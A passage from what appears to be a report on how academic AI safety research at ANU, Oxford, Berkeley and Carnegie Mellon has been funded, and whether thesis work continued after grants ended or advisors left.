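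CHAI had far more funding. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.6 million in 2016 to launch and run for five years, and about $11.4 million in 2021 for another five. If a Berkeley student costs $100,000 a year, the second grant alone could have supported more than 20 students at a time, though it also had to cover staff and events. FOCAL, Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon, is in between, with $3.5 million from two sources.

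### How to test whether the subject continued

The test of whether the subject continued is to search the university's repository for theses on the same safety problem by students who enrolled after the grant ended or the advisor left, and to find out who paid for them.

The enrolment date matters because a doctorate takes years. A student who enrolled before the advisor left may simply be finishing what the two of them had planned. If a doctorate takes about four years in Australia and Britain and at least five in the United States, the first theses that could count would appear at roughly these dates:

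| University | Event | First theses by students who enrolled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ANU | Hutter moves to DeepMind, 2019 | About 2023 |
| Oxford | FHI closes, April 2024 | About 2028 |
| Carnegie Mellon | FOCAL's first grant ends, 2025 | 2030 or later |
| Berkeley | CHAI's second large grant reaches its planned end, about 2026 | 2031 or later |

ANU is the only one of the four where enough time has passed to tell whether the subject continued after the grant ended or the advisor left. The evidence for the other three is weaker and consists of theses that students finished afterward, the courses the department teaches, and whether anyone who could supervise the subject is still there.

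Searching for these theses takes some judgement. A title search for "safety" would miss Fox's *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*. Hyland's thesis would turn up in a search for "incentives", though it is more about self-interest than dangerous machines.

Even a clear result would leave the grant's effect uncertain. If theses stop after a grant ends, the money may have been essential, or students may have switched to language models, as they did in places where the money continued. If theses continue, the grant may have established the subject, or the department might have taken it up anyway. Distinguishing these explanations would require a similar department that never had the grant, and there is no good match among the four universities.

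### Australian National University after Hutter

In 2018, Hutter marked a set of PhD scholarships and a postdoctoral position as "postponed" on his website, *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*. In 2019, he left full-time work in Canberra for DeepMind in London. He is still an honorary professor at ANU, but the page lists no later offer of the scholarships, so they probably never went to a new group of students there.

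Catt's thesis is the obvious candidate for work that continued after the advisor left. Catt began in July 2018 and finished in April 2022, so most of the work came after Hutter had moved. But Catt enrolled before the move, and Hutter remained a supervisor. The other supervisor, Joel Veness, and Laurent Orseau, who also advised Catt, worked at DeepMind in London, which means that much of the guidance for this Canberra doctorate came from company researchers.

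Catt's public grant, DP150104590, also predates the advisor's move, since its number places it in the Australian Research Council's 2015 round. The thesis therefore shows that a student could finish after the advisor left, but not that the subject continued.

The years since 2022 are harder to judge. Hutter, Catt and David Quarel published a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024, while Quarel was completing a PhD at ANU. A thesis by Quarel could be a continuation if it takes up one of the safety problems. A student whose main supervisor works in Canberra would be a better sign, because Hutter supervised Leike, Everitt and Catt. It is too early to conclude that ANU dropped the subject, but its link to the subject still seems to depend on Hutter, who works elsewhere.

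### Oxford after the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. So its scholarships for computer scientists ended because of a conflict with the philosophy faculty, not because computer scientists had lost interest.

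The institute had given doctoral students more than money. Oxford's page on Hammond lists him as one of the institute's DPhil affiliates, and Carey and Everitt first talked about causal models there. Skalse calls it a very special place and says it helped with humanity's survival, though it may have failed to ensure its own.

The computer science department has produced two relevant theses since FHI closed in April 2024. Skalse's, from 2025, is about a safety problem and was funded by FHI. Hyland's, from 2026, is a borderline case. Neither shows that the subject continued without FHI, because both students started well before it closed. It is more significant that Abate, who supervised both Fox and Skalse, is still in the department, as is Wooldridge.

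Abate's group still had doctoral students and funded projects after FHI closed. OXCAV's *Current and Former Members* lists 16 current doctoral students, some of them shared with other professors. Three are still listed as FHI affiliates, although the page also mentions appointments starting in 2025, after the institute had closed. Four students, including one of those three, belong to AIMS. One postdoctoral researcher works on a project for ARIA, the British research agency, and another works on a publicly funded AI hub.

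These entries show who could pay for a successor to Skalse, but they don't give the students' topics, so they don't show whether there is one. The ARIA post may be close to the subject. David Dalrymple set up ARIA's programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, and he wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Skalse, Abate and others. But Abate's group already did this kind of work, proving that a given system meets a specification, for other machines. If the safety money now goes to verification, the group may keep its concern about AI but move away from questions about an agent's goals.

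AIMS is the more general source of support. Its director, Michael Osborne, supervised Cohen. AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2023/2024* reports more than 250 applicants in a year and, in an earlier foreword, about a dozen places. The EPSRC and companies such as Sony and Microsoft fund AIMS. Students could take a module called "Cooperative AI: Foundations & Frontiers" and another on the safety and governance of autonomous systems.

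One AIMS student presented a paper at IJCAI in 2024 on cooperation and alignment in delegation games, where an artificial agent's goals may differ from those of the person it acts for, or the agents may fail to cooperate. The paper is clearly agent theory with a safety application, but most of the research in the review is on other subjects, such as computer vision, satellite images and sleep monitoring. AIMS therefore has room for safety-minded students but gives the department no particular reason to recruit them.

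Oxford therefore looks more likely than ANU to continue the subject. It lost an institute but kept two professors who had supervised the work, and Fox had already shown that public money could pay for it. The outcome will be clear around 2028 and will depend on whether students who never met anyone at FHI still choose these problems.

### Berkeley while Russell is there

At Berkeley, the subject has not yet had to continue without grant funding. CHAI's first large grant covered five years from 2016, and Open Philanthropy renewed it in 2021. Hadfield-Menell and Gleave finished in 2021 and 2022, so their theses can't show what would have happened without the renewal.

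Anca Dragan, one of the two main advisors, has partly left. She directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind but is still an associate professor at Berkeley, and she co-wrote *AssistanceZero* in 2025. This is a smaller loss than Hutter's departure was for ANU, because an associate professor can keep advising students more easily than an honorary professor in another country can.

Russell's two students in the 2026 class also worked mainly on subjects other than assistance games. A safety centre can therefore move away from agent theory even when it has a full budget and its founder is still there, so money seems less decisive here than at the other universities.

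If CHAI's grants stopped, Berkeley's students could still apply for National Science Foundation fellowships or teach to cover their fees, as students in other subjects do. Russell would be harder to replace. The 2026 paper on learning algorithms for assistance games is encouraging because it connects the subject to learning theory, which has many specialists. One of them could supervise a thesis on assistance games without sharing Russell's view of AI risk.

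### Carnegie Mellon and its main donor

FOCAL began with two grants. In its *Announcements*, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes $500,000 for the lab as its first major grant and says the Center on Emerging Risk Research would provide another $3 million. The foundation also invited prospective PhD students to apply to Carnegie Mellon's computer science department, so the donors clearly hoped to pay for doctorates as well as papers.

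One donor supplied nearly all of FOCAL's known founding money, either directly or through the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation started with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, which EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* identifies as the new name of the Center on Emerging Risk Research. If that donor's priorities change, FOCAL could lose both sources at once.

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists its grant as running from 2021 to 2025. The larger grant has no published end date. If the lab has spent $500,000 a year since it opened in 2022, the $3.5 million will last until about 2029. At $1 million a year, the money would have run out in early 2026. The lab was still operating in February 2026, when Filan introduced Oesterheld as its assistant director, but it may still have been spending the larger grant.

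Without either grant, Carnegie Mellon would still have Conitzer, whose related work began before FOCAL existed, and Tuomas Sandholm, another well-known game theorist. ML Anthology lists Sandholm as a co-author of Tewolde and Oesterheld's recent papers on imperfect recall and on symmetries in games. Mathematical work on these topics has a good chance of continuing because it already interests people who don't need a safety reason to study it.

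Work on program equilibrium and safe Pareto improvements seems more likely to end, because Oesterheld, who did much to bring these questions to the group, has left for Redwood. Conitzer could supervise another thesis on them, but a student would have to choose them over easier topics. Tewolde, the most likely next student, holds a fellowship from the Cooperative AI Foundation, so some of his funding probably also comes indirectly from the same donor.

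### Where the work continued without the department

A subject can do well after its original department loses interest. That would be good for anyone who cares about the results, but it wouldn't show that the department had adopted them.

Universal AI is the clearest case of the subject continuing elsewhere. Hutter gave a keynote called "ASI Safety via AIXI" at the Australian AI Safety Forum in 2024 (ASI is artificial superintelligence), and in 2025 announced an online hub for people who work on the theory. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, is first author of a 2025 paper with Hutter on grains of truth, the problem at the end of Leike's thesis. Cohen brought the related work on cautious agents to Berkeley. When Cohen and colleagues showed how an agent could exploit an imitator, Cohen and Russell were at Berkeley, Hutter was at DeepMind and Bengio was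 in Montreal. None was then a full-time researcher at ANU or Oxford, where the ideas had developed.

Work on safe Pareto improvements has also spread. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) announces a March 2026 seminar on the topic by Nathaniel Sauerberg, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin who was earlier a visitor at FOCAL.

The concept of a safe Pareto improvement came from Oesterheld and Conitzer's work at two universities. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit where Sauerberg and Oesterheld had both worked, now has a research programme that sets questions for other people to answer using the concept. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* starts from a danger in letting AI systems make binding commitments. Suppose two systems can each commit a successor to demanding 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other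 has done. Both may commit before either finds out what the other did. The demands then add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. A safe Pareto improvement could make such a clash less destructive.

Skalse works at a university, though not at Oxford. According to King's College London's *Joar Skalse*, Skalse co-founded a startup, ran it in 2025 and 2026, and then became a postdoctoral researcher in technical AI safety at King's. This raises the number of known careers from the seven counted earlier to eight, and the number of postdocs to two. In *Joar Skalse*, Skalse also points to recent work on the foundations of reward learning, the subject of the thesis.

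In most of these cases the ideas spread through people who already knew each other. Wyeth wrote with Hutter, Sauerberg wrote with Oesterheld, and Cohen has worked with Hutter throughout. Most academic subjects spread this way when they are small, but it means the subject still depends much more on a few dozen people and their friendships than on departments that would look for a replacement when one of them left.

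### Money for new theses in 2025 and 2026

A student who wants to write a thesis like these now has more possible sources of funding than Leike did, especially if the thesis is about several agents. The largest recent offer is the June 2026 call from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced grants of up to $300,000 in one tier and up to $1 million in another, with a deadline of 9 August. University researchers could apply, so an advisor could use a grant to support students.

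The funders want research on the risks from many agents built and deployed by different people. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* argues that making each model safe by itself is not enough, which is also the premise of Conitzer's lab. A thesis on program equilibrium could fit if its author can connect it to systems people are likely to deploy, but one about a single ideal agent that tampers with its reward probably wouldn't.

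Fellowships for individual students are harder to get. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepted fewer than 6% of applicants for its 14 places for 2026. One fellow is Chandler Smith, a new doctoral student in Oxford's Torr Vision Group. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page on Smith, the research covers negotiation between AI systems, human oversight of more capable ones, and tests of how agents behave. These questions overlap with Oesterheld's and Hammond's, but the work sounds more experimental.

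The Cooperative AI Foundation's research grants cover a similar range. It gave Eugene Vinitsky $150,974 for 2024 and 2025 to work on AI systems that adapt quickly and safely to new teams. An advisor could build a thesis around that problem, and the thesis could be good safety research without containing any theorems about ideal agents.

Students writing theses about single agents now have fewer funding options. FHI's scholarships are gone, and the Future of Life Institute took no fellowship applications in the fall of 2026. A student who wants to continue Everitt's or Cohen's work can still ask Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for funding or look for a professor with a suitable grant. The student could also use an ordinary scholarship, as Leike did, without having to persuade a safety funder, but would need a supervisor willing to take on the subject.
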